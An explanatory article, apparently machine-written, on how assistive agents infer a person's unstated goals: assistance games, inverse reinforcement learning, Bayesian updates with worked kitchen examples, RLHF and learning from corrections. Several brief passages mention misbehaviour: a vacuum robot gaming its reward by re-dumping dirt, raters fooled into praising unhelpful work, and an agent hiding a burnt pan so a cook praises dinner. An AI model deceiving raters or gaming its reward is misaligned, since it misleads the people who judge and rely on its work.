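# How assistive agents learn what people want when no goal is specified

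## What does it mean to assist someone whose goal nobody has written down?

An assistive agent is a machine that acts for a person, such as software that opens the right folder, a robot that hands over a tool, or a language model that drafts a letter. Designers usually tell a machine what counts as success before it starts. In the cases covered here, they cannot or do not, so the agent has to work out the goal from the person's actions and reactions while already helping. Research on this problem draws on decision theory, robotics and, more recently, the training of language models. The standard mathematical model is the assistance game, in which a person and an agent pursue the same goal but only the person knows what it is.

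Suppose a person in a kitchen gets up from the table and starts walking towards the counter, wanting either tea or soup. A household robot has to decide how to help, but nobody has told it which one the person wants. The kettle and the stove are side by side, so the first few steps look the same in both cases. The robot can fetch a mug, fetch a soup pot, boil water (which both tea and soup need) or wait. The person knows what they want, but would soon tire of being asked every evening.

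### Why a reward function is often missing

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by trial and error, describes such a scene in four terms. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as where the person stands and what is on the stove. An *action* is a move that can change the state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly by assigning probabilities to several. A *reward function* scores each outcome or action by how good it is, and training adjusts the policy to make the total score as high as possible. Whoever writes the reward function therefore determines what the agent will do, even in situations they never thought about.

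Writing the goal down as a reward function works well where the rules already fix who has won, as in Go. Elsewhere it goes wrong in ways that are easy to understand in hindsight. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook case in which a vacuum robot, rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt, does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Leaving something out of the reward function causes as much trouble as getting something wrong. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) points out that an agent has no reason to care about anything its reward function omits, so the designer must also specify the far larger space of what not to do. For example, a reward for getting tea to the table doesn't penalize flooding the counter on the way.

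Some goals are very hard to write down as a reward function. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear what function of camera pixels and joint angles would measure how well the egg is scrambled.

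*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest built on Minecraft tasks that have no reward functions. It argues that agents go wrong by treating a reward function as the sole authority on what to do in every circumstance, when it is only evidence, possibly flawed, of what the designer wanted. The same is true of instructions. In the paper's example, a woman asks her assistant to buy a diamond necklace without noticing that she will then be unable to pay her rent. A good assistant would mention the rent before buying the necklace. If even an explicit order is only evidence, then footsteps, corrections and complaints can be evidence too, and the agent has to infer from them what the person wants.

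### Hidden, recognisable and unsettled goals

"No well-defined goal" can mean three quite different things, and a method that suits one of them may fail on another.

Sometimes the person has a clear goal that the agent can't see. This is true of the kitchen example and of one of the earliest experiments. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) had 12 computer science graduate students cook in a simulated kitchen with eight recipes. The agent watched without knowing which recipe the student was following, and could open shelves, fetch ingredients, mix and heat. It could not pour, because pouring is irreversible. With help, the students took 1,175 actions to make dishes that would have taken them at least 3,188 alone, an average saving of about 64%. A version of the agent that tended to wait until one recipe clearly stood out saved about 54%. The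 sample is small, and the agent had the complete list of recipes in advance, which it would not have in a real kitchen. Within those limits the result is strong, because the baseline was the fewest actions needed to cook alone, and real people take extra steps.

In other cases the person can recognise success but cannot specify or demonstrate it. Few people can say how much salt a soup needs, though most can taste when it is right. For goals like these, Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips of a simulated robot, each a second or two long, and asked which clip was better. They fitted a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts how a person would judge an outcome, to the answers, and trained the agent to score well on the model while they continued to collect comparisons. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and a version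 of it is now used to train most language-model assistants. It took about an hour of human time to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. A goal that nobody can write down also has no exact test of success, so the evidence that the backflip worked is that people watched it and thought it did.

Sometimes the person has not settled on a goal at all. Someone may get up from the table wanting something warm but nothing more specific. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a person who is still trying out ways of arranging a desk. An agent that assumes the person's preferences are settled will conclude that the most frequent arrangement is the favourite. Suppose the person tries one layout, finds it tolerable and repeats it. The agent then sets up that layout every time, so the person never sees a better one, and each repetition seems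 to confirm that it is the favourite. Chan and colleagues prove that when a person always picks what has looked best so far and an agent copies the most frequent choice, the pair can stay stuck with an inferior option forever. An agent that allows for the person's learning can do better, for instance by setting up a layout that is easier on the back and that the person would not have tried. By doing so, the agent helps form the person's preferences as well as learning them.

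### The assistance game

The formal model starts from the hidden goal. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, who trained an agent to help people build houses in Minecraft, state it compactly. With lightly adapted notation, an assistance game has these parts:

- $S$, the set of possible states of the world.
- $A^H$ and $A^R$, the actions open to the person and to the agent. The letters stand for "human" and "robot", as in most of the literature.
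- $P(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, the probability that the world moves to state $s'$ when the person does $a^H$ and the agent does $a^R$ in state $s$.
- $\Theta$, the set of possible goals. A single goal is written $\theta$.
- $p(s_1, \theta)$, the *prior*: how probable each starting state and goal are before anyone has acted.
- $r(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, the reward, which depends on the state, on both actions and on the goal. Person and agent share it.
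- $\gamma$, a discount factor between 0 and 1. Below 1, it makes later rewards count for less.

The starting state and the goal $\theta$ are drawn at random from a prior. Only the person sees the goal. At each step, the person and the agent both observe the state and act, they receive the same reward, and the environment moves to its next state. The agent is scored on this reward but cannot observe it during play, because it could otherwise work out the goal from the reward values.

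The person's policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$ gives the probability of each action in a given state with a given goal. The agent's policy is $\pi_R(a^R \mid h_t)$, where the history $h_t = (s_1, a^H_1, a^R_1, \ldots, s_t)$ lists every state and action up to step $t$. A pair of policies is as good as the total reward that it earns on average:

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\, r(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

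Here $T$ is the number of steps, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the prior, chance in the world, and any randomness in the two policies.

In the kitchen, $\Theta$ contains two goals, tea and soup. Some invented rewards for the agent's first move make the problem concrete:

| The agent's action | Reward if the goal is tea | Reward if the goal is soup |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a mug | +1 | −1 |
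| Fetch a soup pot | −1 | +1 |
| Boil water | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

If tea and soup are equally likely, fetching the mug and fetching the pot each have an expected reward of zero, while boiling water is worth 0.5 whatever the person wants. Fetching the mug becomes the better choice only when the probability of tea rises above 75%. The agent would be a perfect helper if it knew which one the person wanted, and it can look for that information in the person's behaviour.

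This is why the agent's policy depends on the history. The current state may show a person standing at the counter with empty hands, but only the history shows that they walked past the soup bowls a moment ago without stopping. The agent doesn't need to store the whole history, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the person and the agent can do as well as possible with policies that use only the current state and the agent's *belief*, its probability distribution over possible goals.

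How much a footstep should change the assistant's belief about what the person wants depends on the person's whole policy. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies this dependence as a distinctive feature of assistance games. A step towards the kettle is good evidence for tea if people who want soup rarely go that way. But if this person also fills the kettle for soup, the same step is almost no evidence for tea.

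Most people's behaviour in the morning suggests that they want coffee. Because the reward in the assistance game is shared, the agent earns its reward when the person gets the coffee. The shared reward also avoids a problem with having the agent learn the person's reward function and adopt it as its own. Such an agent would want coffee itself, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that nobody wants a robot that does.

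The definition still assumes that the goal stays fixed, that the person knows it from the first step, and that it belongs to a set $\Theta$ that the agent already has. The tea drinker fits these assumptions. The soup taster fits less naturally, if we let $\theta$ stand for a taste that the person can apply but not describe. The desk arranger does not fit, and Chan and colleagues had to change the model for that case so that the person also starts out not knowing the reward and discovers it by trying things.

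### Where the model came from

Inferring the goal is the older half of the problem. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) trace it to 1964, when Kalman posed the problem of inverse optimal control in control engineering. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* restated it in terms of reinforcement learning. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) looks for a reward function that explains good behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given a reward function. Ng and Russell recognised that many reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well. This ambiguity need not prevent an agent from helping. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that an agent can perform nearly as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, even if it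 never recovers that function.

In IRL, however, the learner only observes. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) had it help the person too, in a model they called a hidden-goal Markov decision process, where the agent sees everything except the person's goal and takes helpful actions as the person pursues it. They also showed that choosing the best action is PSPACE-complete even when nothing happens by chance, so nobody knows an efficient general method for it. Fern and colleagues developed the model in full in 2014 and included the kitchen experiment among their tests.

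In that model, the person is part of the environment. Their habits need not be sensible, but they don't change their behavior to teach the agent. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a second player, in a framework they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, now more often called the assistance game. The person can then choose to teach the agent, and has a reason to because the two share a reward. But this assumes coordination, because the best pair of policies in theory is one that the two would have agreed on beforehand, and people make no such agreement with a kitchen robot. Later work often returns partway to the earlier model. Laidlaw and colleagues fix a model of how the person behaves and train the agent to respond to it as well as possible.

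### A judge outside the scene or a person inside it

The person's role in RLHF differs from their role in an assistance game. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the raters were contractors who read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then judged clips. They did not act in the simulated world and had no goal of their own at stake. In an assistance game, the person whose goal counts acts alongside the agent, and each of their actions can both advance the goal, such as making soup, and inform the agent about it.

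Christiano and colleagues regard their method as a special case of the assistance game in which the person can only state preferences. That fits the definition, but Laidlaw and colleagues stress the method's practical drawbacks. Raters can be fooled into praising unhelpful work, and an agent scored on the rating of each reply has little reason to stay unsure or ask a question. They argue that an assistance game removes the incentive to deceive because the agent's score depends on the person's true goal rather than on anyone's rating.

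This is correct within the model, but nobody can compute a living person's true reward, so the agent has to learn using a *human model*, an assumption about how a person with a given goal behaves. Laidlaw and colleagues trained with simulated builders whose goals the training program knew, and they acknowledge that an agent that misunderstands how people communicate could do poorly with real ones. The weak point in an assistance game is therefore the accuracy of the human model rather than the rater's judgement. That is probably an improvement, since a human model can be compared with what people do, though it could still be wrong.

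Once the agent works in the person's kitchen, it also affects the person whose goal it is trying to infer. It can change how the person acts, since someone who notices it watching may walk straight to the kettle to make their goal clear. It can change what the person reports, since the cook may praise a dinner if the agent has hidden the burnt pan. It can also change what the person wants. Someone who got up for tea may decide they want soup after smelling one that the agent started on a guess.

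## How does an agent infer a goal from what a person does?

An assistive agent can infer a person's goal by predicting what the person would do under each goal they might have, then checking which predictions fit what they did. This reverses ordinary planning, which starts from a goal and works out what to do. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed this method as an account of how people interpret one another's behaviour, and tested it by asking people to judge where animated figures in simple mazes were heading.

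### One step in the kitchen

The agent begins with a list of candidate goals and a prior probability for each. In the kitchen example, the goals are making tea and making soup, each with a prior probability of 0.5.

The agent then works out how good each action would be for a person with each goal. The value of action $a$ in state $s$ under goal $\theta$, written $Q(s, a; \theta)$, is the immediate reward plus the best total that the person could still collect afterwards. In Baker and colleagues' mazes, the figure lost about one unit per step until it reached its goal, and the same penalty works here. Suppose the kettle is now at the far left of the counter and the stove at the far right, with the person in between. If they want tea, a step left brings them one step nearer to the kettle and a step right takes them one step further away, so walking left is worth 2 units more than walking right.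 If they want soup, walking left is worth 2 units less.

Real people do not always take the better option, so the agent turns these values into probabilities. The usual formula is

$$P(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q(s, a; \theta)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q(s, a'; \theta)\right)}$$

A person who behaves this way is *Boltzmann-rational*: better actions are more likely, but worse ones still happen. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. Only differences in value matter, so we can set the value of walking right to 0. With $\beta = 1$,

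$$P(\text{left} \mid \text{tea}) = \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + e^{0}} = \frac{7.39}{8.39} \approx 0.88, \qquad P(\text{left} \mid \text{soup}) = \frac{e^{-2}}{e^{-2} + e^{0}} = \frac{0.135}{1.135} \approx 0.12$$

Finally, the agent sees the person step left and updates its belief $b$ by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each goal by the probability of the observed action under that goal, then rescales so that the results add up to 1:

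$$b_{\text{new}}(\text{tea}) = \frac{0.88 \times 0.5}{0.88 \times 0.5 + 0.12 \times 0.5} = 0.88$$

A second step left starts from the new belief:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\text{tea}) = \frac{0.88 \times 0.88}{0.88 \times 0.88 + 0.12 \times 0.12} \approx 0.98$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the same footsteps are much weaker evidence. The chance of a step left is $e^{0.2}/(e^{0.2} + 1) \approx 0.55$ for someone who wants tea and 0.45 for someone who wants soup. After one step left, the agent's belief that the person wants tea is 0.55, and after two it is $0.55^2 / (0.55^2 + 0.45^2) \approx 0.60$.

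| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a step left if the goal is tea | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Chance of a step left if the goal is soup | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Belief in tea after one step left | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Belief in tea after two steps left | 0.98 | 0.60 |

Fetching a mug is better than boiling water once the agent is more than 75% sure of the goal. The agent passes that threshold after one step at $\beta = 1$, but needs six at $\beta = 0.1$, and by then the person may have reached the kettle.

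A person with $\beta = 0$ chooses at random, so their behaviour reveals nothing about their goal. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the person takes only the best action, or splits evenly between actions that tie for best. The agent does not observe $\beta$ directly. It is part of the agent's model of the person, so two agents that use different values of $\beta$ will reach different conclusions from watching the same person.

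### Actions that suit both goals

With the kettle back beside the stove, each step towards the counter is equally likely under both goals, so Bayes' rule leaves the belief at 0.5 however many such steps the person takes. A higher $\beta$ doesn't help, because the agent learns only from actions that are more likely under one goal than the other.

An agent can learn something from an action that is a best choice under two goals if the person had more good alternatives under one of them. Suppose boiling water is the only sensible way to start making tea, but soup can be started equally well by boiling water or chopping onions. A perfectly reliable person then always boils water first for tea, but only half the time for soup. Seeing the person boil water therefore raises the agent's belief in tea from 1/2 to 2/3. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves a general limit on what one action can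 reveal when it is optimal under several goals. In this example the limit is 2/3, however reliable the agent assumes the person to be.

### From single steps to whole routes

The formula so far treats each step as a separate choice. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same exponential rule to whole *trajectories*, the complete sequences of states and actions from start to finish. They describe a trajectory $\zeta$ by a list of feature counts $f_\zeta$, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. The goal parameter $\theta$ is now a list of weights, one for each feature, and the reward of a trajectory is the weighted sum $\theta^\top f_\zeta$. Then

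$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp\left(\theta^\top f_\zeta\right)}{Z(\theta)}$$

where $Z(\theta)$ adds up the numerator over every possible trajectory. Two routes with the same reward are equally likely, and better routes are exponentially more likely.

The method's name comes from how Ziebart and colleagues dealt with the ambiguity that Ng and Russell had recognised. Infinitely many reward functions fit a person's behaviour, including one that gives zero to everything, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). Many probability distributions over routes also reproduce the average feature counts in the data. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preference between routes beyond what those averages require. That choice leads to the exponential formula. It also gives the agent a principled way to pick an explanation, but doesn't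 prove that the explanation matches the person's real reasons.

To fit the weights, the learner compares each feature's average count in the observed trajectories with the average that its current weights predict, then adjusts that feature's weight by an amount that depends on the difference. If drivers make fewer hard left turns than predicted, the weight on hard left turns goes down. The number of possible routes grows exponentially with their length, so Ziebart and colleagues add up the routes' contributions recursively, working back from the places where a route can end, instead of listing every route.

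A model that scores single steps can give equally good routes different probabilities, depending on where the roads fork. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. One leaves A by its own road, while the other two share a first road and then split. The model divides the probability evenly at A, giving 50% to the route with its own road and 25% to each of the others. On the return journey the roads fork in different places, so the probabilities change even though the routes are the same. The trajectory model scores whole routes, so it gives each one a third in both directions.

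Ziebart and colleagues tested this on more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They modeled the road network as a planning problem with over 300,000 road segments, described by 22 features. They then predicted the routes of 7,403 held-out trips, given the start and destination. The trajectory model's best guess covered at least 90% of the driver's actual route on 53.0% of trips, compared with 50.4% for the step-by-step model and 43.1% for choosing the fastest route. The gain over the step-by-step model is statistically significant but small, so that simpler model is often a reasonable approximation.

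An assistive agent needs the reverse of that test, since it sees part of the route and wants the destination. If the driver has gone from A to B, Bayes' rule gives each possible destination $g$ a probability of

$$P(g \mid \zeta_{A \to B}) \propto \frac{\sum_{\zeta: B \to g} \exp(\theta^\top f_\zeta)}{\sum_{\zeta: A \to g} \exp(\theta^\top f_\zeta)}\; P(g)$$

The top of the fraction adds up the routes still available from B, and the bottom adds up all the routes that were available from A. Driving towards $g$ leaves a shorter journey, which raises the fraction. In one of their examples with five destinations, a driver heads west, which is a poor way to reach the three destinations in the east, so those become improbable. The route so far gives little evidence about which of the other two the driver wants, so the agent splits its belief between them mainly according to the prior.

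### People who plan only a few steps ahead

Both versions require the value of every option, which usually means solving the planning problem for every candidate goal in advance. This is easy in a kitchen with two goals but impractical in a large environment. The Boltzmann model also explains mistakes implausibly. A Boltzmann-rational person knows the value of every action perfectly and sometimes picks a worse one anyway, whereas real people more often go wrong because they did not think far enough ahead.

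A person might walk two steps left towards the kettle, remember that the mugs are in the dishwasher on the right, and walk back. In the calculation above, the two steps right exactly cancel the two steps left, so the agent's belief that the person wants tea returns to 0.5. A human observer who knew where the mugs were would probably become more confident that the person wants tea.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, build this kind of mistake into the human model. Their simulated person searches for a plan but gives up after considering a random number of states, which is rarely very large. The person then carries out the partial plan that looked most promising, and plans again when it runs out or when something unexpected happens. The randomness comes from the planning, since the actions simply follow the plan.

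To infer the goal, the agent keeps a collection of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. Programmers call these guesses *particles*. At each new observation the agent does the following:

1. It extends only those plans that have run out or no longer fit the situation.
2. It raises the weight of guesses that predicted the observation well and lowers the rest.
3. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, it drops the weak ones and copies the strong ones.

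The agent's belief in each goal is that goal's share of the total weight. Because the agent models the person as planning along the way, it can do the same and never has to work out a complete policy for every goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that ten particles per goal were enough in their main tests.

One of those tests was a maze where a character must collect keys and open doors to reach one of three gems. Standard Bayesian IRL, which computes a full Boltzmann-rational policy for each gem, could not finish its calculation properly. Three quarters of the way through a run, it ranked the right gem first 33% of the time, no better than guessing, and took an average of 154 seconds per step. The planning model ranked the right gem first 74% of the time and took under a second per step. In a taxi problem with only 125 states, where the full calculation is feasible, standard IRL scored 92%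 and the planning model 67%. So partial planning is better mainly when a problem is too big to solve outright.

Many of the test runs came from the same kind of simulated planner that the planning model assumes, which gives it an advantage in the comparison. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore also tested it on the behaviour of five people, and it ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the gem maze and 73% in a word-spelling puzzle. In a separate pilot, eight people watched ten recorded runs, six of them with detours or failures, and judged which gem the character wanted. The planning model's goal estimates correlated with their judgments at 0.89. Those of standard IRL correlated at 0.51, even though it was given the recorded runs in advance so that it could finish its calculation. When the character turned back for a forgotten key, standard IRL kept favouring the wrong gem, because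 it allows any undone step to be random noise. These samples are very small, but the detours show clearly why the two models' results differ.

### Language models that propose and score goals

All these methods need someone to write down the candidate goals and build a planner for them. Language models can do some of this work because they are trained on a great deal of text about what people do and why. The simplest approach uses a language model for the whole inference. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a model a formal description of a planning problem, a list of possible goals and the actions observed so far, and asks it to score each goal so that the scores add up to 1. These scores may not match the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give. Other designs keep an explicit calculation. In *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026), a language model lists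 possible goals, such as a cereal or oatmeal breakfast, from logs of a person's daily activities, and a particle method then tracks which goal the person is pursuing.

A language model can also do both jobs within inverse planning, proposing hypotheses and estimating how likely the observed actions are under each. This can be accurate but slow. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested AutoToM, a method of this kind, on two-choice questions about what a person searching an apartment wants or believes. With the small model Qwen3-4B, AutoToM raised accuracy from 43% to 55% but used about 16 times as much computation as answering directly. They left such methods out of their tests of live assistance because the methods were too slow to keep up with a person.

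### MindZero: training a model to do the inference

MindZero moves the expensive part into training. Zhang and colleagues show a language model what a person has done so far and have it produce several hypotheses about the person's goal, with a probability for each. Nobody labels the correct goal. The training program instead rewards hypotheses that explain the observed actions. For hypotheses $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_N$ with stated probabilities $q_1, \ldots, q_N$, the reward in the notation used here is

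$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \left[\log P(a_{1:t} \mid \theta_i, s_{1:t}) + \log P(\theta_i)\right] - \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \log q_i$$

The first term inside the brackets is high when the actions up to time $t$ are likely under the hypothesis, and the second is high when the hypothesis is plausible to begin with. The last sum is the entropy of the stated probabilities, and it rewards the model for spreading probability over several hypotheses.

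The kitchen example shows why this trains a model to follow Bayes' rule. After one step left at $\beta = 1$, the correct belief is 88% tea and 12% soup. A model that states this belief receives a reward of −0.69, compared with −0.82 for stating 100% tea and −1.13 for staying at 50–50. Without the entropy term, the correct belief would score −1.06 and certainty would still score −0.82, so training would push the model to be overconfident. For any fixed list of distinct hypotheses, the full reward is highest when the stated probabilities equal those given by Bayes' rule.

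Zhang and colleagues got the likelihoods from a planner in a simple grid world and from a much larger language model in a simulated household. The trained model therefore learns whatever assumptions about people are built into the planner or the larger model, even though it no longer has to run either one when it helps someone.

Their main test was proactive assistance, where a helper watches someone work and joins in without being asked. They measured the *speed-up*:

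$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{T_{\text{human}}}{T_{\text{collab}}} - 1$$

Here $T_{\text{human}}$ is the time the task takes when the helper stands still, and $T_{\text{collab}}$ is the time it takes with the helper's help. A task that takes 60 steps alone and 50 with help has a speed-up of 20%. The speed-up is negative if the helper makes the task take longer.

In the grid world, a simulated person wanted to put two of eight objects next to each other. Two small models trained with MindZero gave speed-ups of 23.0% and 24.5%, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, large commercial models since overtaken by newer ones, gave none. The large models' guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked anything up. The comparison is not quite even, because Zhang and colleagues told only the MindZero models that the person always goes to the nearer object first.

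The household results are a better guide. The simulated person set tables, prepared food and loaded a fridge or dishwasher, and the helper had to work out which objects they wanted, how many, and where to put them:

| Model inferring the goal | Speed-up in the simulated household |
|---|---|
| Random guesses | −2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with MindZero | 19.1% |

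The training worked better for some models than for others. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, reached only 4.3%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to poor examples they used to teach it the output format.

A helper that waits until it is certain of the goal acts too late to be useful, but one that commits early to the wrong goal can do worse than nothing, because it has to abandon the work and start again. When Zhang and colleagues retrained Qwen3-4B to give only its single best guess, the speed-up fell from 19.1% to 10.3%. When they kept several hypotheses but removed the entropy term, it fell to 5.2%. Removing the check on whether goals were plausible reduced it only to 17.0%. Much of the benefit evidently comes from keeping an accurate record of the alternatives.

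Twelve university students also did the household test, controlling a character in the simulated apartment. MindZero sped them up by 19.7% on average and Gemini 3 Flash by 23.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant in such a small group. The untrained Qwen3-4B sped them up by 2.6% on average and slowed them down on two of the four tasks. On one of those two, people needed 47 steps on their own, 44 with MindZero and 58 with the untrained model.

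## What do ratings, corrections and everyday reactions add?

An agent can also learn from what people do to it, such as rating its work, pushing its arm aside, switching it off or thanking it. This evidence is harder to interpret than a step towards the kettle, which brings the person closer to having tea, because a person pushes a robot's arm only to achieve something else. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed treating every piece of feedback as a choice among the things the person could have done. The agent then works out what each option would have led it to do.

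### Feedback as a choice

The agent needs two things to interpret feedback this way. The *choice set* $C$ contains the options the person had. The *grounding* $\psi$ turns each option $c$ into the trajectory that would follow if the person chose it. An option is worth as much as its trajectory, so the Boltzmann-rational formula for footsteps carries over:

$$P(c \mid \theta, C) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, r(\psi(c); \theta)\right)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\left(\beta\, r(\psi(c'); \theta)\right)}$$

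If an option could lead to several trajectories, the formula uses their average reward. The agent then updates its belief about the goal with Bayes' rule, as before.

Suppose the kitchen robot sets off to fetch the soup pot and the person presses the stop button. The person chose between making the robot stay put and letting it fetch the pot. Fetching the pot is worth −1 if the person wants tea and +1 if they want soup, while staying put is worth 0. With $\beta = 1$, someone who wants tea presses stop with probability $e^0/(e^0 + e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, and someone who wants soup does so with probability 0.27. The agent's belief in tea therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.73. Leaving the button alone would have been equally strong evidence for soup, if the person was watching and could reach the button.

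When a person pushes the robot's arm, the choice set contains every push they could have given at that moment. A push moves the arm at only one instant, so the grounding has to fill in the rest of the path. Jeon and colleagues bend the planned path smoothly through the new point and keep its ends fixed. If the arm is about to carry a full mug over a laptop and the person pushes it 10 cm to the left, the new path curves around the laptop to the same endpoint. The agent compares this path with those that other pushes would have produced.

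### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

When someone compares two video clips or two written replies, the choice set is simply the pair in front of them. The formula becomes

$$P(\zeta_1 \text{ chosen over } \zeta_2 \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\zeta_1; \theta)}}{e^{\beta r(\zeta_1; \theta)} + e^{\beta r(\zeta_2; \theta)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\left(r(\zeta_1; \theta) - r(\zeta_2; \theta)\right)}}$$

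The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, ranks items from paired comparisons. RLHF uses it to turn people's choices into a reward model.

Suppose two soups are worth 3 and 2 to a person. With $\beta = 1$, the person picks the better one with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73%. RLHF works backward from choices to scores, so if people pick soup A over soup B 73% of the time, the reward model should score A one unit higher. If they also pick B over soup C 73% of the time, A should score two units above C, which predicts that people will pick A over C 88% of the time. Here too, only the gaps matter, so scores of 103 and 102 fit the choices as well as 3 and 2.

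After each answer, training raises the chosen option's score and lowers the other's. The change is larger when the model had given the chosen option a lower probability. It is ten times as large at a probability of 50% as at 95%.

### What else could the person have done?

With a push, the agent has to assume what the alternatives were, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can lead to worse inferences about the reward. Suppose the agent wants to know whether the mug should pass a little clear of the laptop or as far away as possible. Some invented rewards show the problem:

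| Push | Reward if a small gap is enough | Reward if further is always better |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm | 2 | 2 |
| 20 cm | 1 | 4 |

The person pushes the arm 10 cm. If their only alternative was to leave the arm alone, this push has a probability of 88% under both goals, and the agent learns nothing about which is right. If they could also have pushed it 20 cm, the probability of the 10 cm push is 67% if a small gap is enough and 12% if it isn't, so the agent's belief that a small gap is enough rises from 50% to 85%. But if the arm was too stiff to move any further, the agent has become confident for no good reason and will keep carrying mugs too close to the laptop.

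An agent can also learn from what a person could have said but didn't. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. An agent that considers this will keep moving and avoid the water. Praise and punishment also depend on the alternatives, because people tend to judge a robot against what they expected it to do. Jeon and colleagues therefore interpret a punishment as a sign that the person preferred the behaviour they expected.

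An agent can combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, as long as each depends only on the goal and not on the others. It can also choose which kind to ask for. In Jeon and colleagues' tests, demonstrations were most informative when the agent knew little, and comparisons became more useful later for settling the details.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

A single push on a robot arm changes many things at once. Pushing the arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and the person may have wanted any of these. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the robot instead repeats the same motion while the person moves objects around until that motion becomes acceptable. Since the motion stays the same, only the changes to the objects can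 have made it acceptable.

Their system, FERRET, learns from *traces*, recordings that start where a problem is serious and end where it has gone away. Bradley-Terry comparisons between points on a trace train the system to give later points a lower cost. In the most telling test, the robot had to avoid a laptop but could ignore the cup beside it. With traces in which the robot moved, none of the four models that Ngui and colleagues compared could identify which object mattered, and all of them learned to avoid the area around both. With traces in which the laptop moved, one model learned roughly the right area, two learned to avoid too wide an area, and the fourth, an older design with little information about the objects, did not connect the cost with the laptop.

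Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves. Their test shows that moving the laptop provides information that moving the arm doesn't, but it doesn't show that people at home would think to move the laptop.

### When people step in

A person who corrects a robot also decides when to do it. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, studied 3,585 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it put shaped blocks into coloured holes. The arm sometimes headed for the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one. The participants believed the arm was learning from them, but it followed a fixed plan.

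Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict when a person would step in if the block belonged in a particular place. Bayes' rule then favours the places for which the person's actual timing was likely. Someone who wants the blue hole, for example, might step in as soon as the arm turns towards the red one. For corrections in the first 90% of the planned motion, timing combined with where the person grabbed the arm and which way they first moved it located the target better than timing alone or position and direction alone. When corrections from the last 10% were included, the combination did worse than position and direction alone. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go, because people usually released the arm very close to the target. It would mainly be useful for letting a robot start helping before the person has finished correcting it.

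Two of the three researchers then used the moments before and after a correction as comparisons. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, took 876 corrections from the same 120 people and tried several assumptions about what those people preferred. One was that people prefer the corrected path to the one it replaced. Another was that the robot's behaviour gets steadily worse in the person's eyes until they step in, so each moment is better than the next. The models had to infer the target and forecast how soon the person would intervene:

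| Comparisons used for training | Error in the inferred target | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Whole corrected path better than whole planned path | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| Corrected path better than planned path at each point | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Each moment before the correction better than the next | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Behaviour improves to a peak, then gets worse | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

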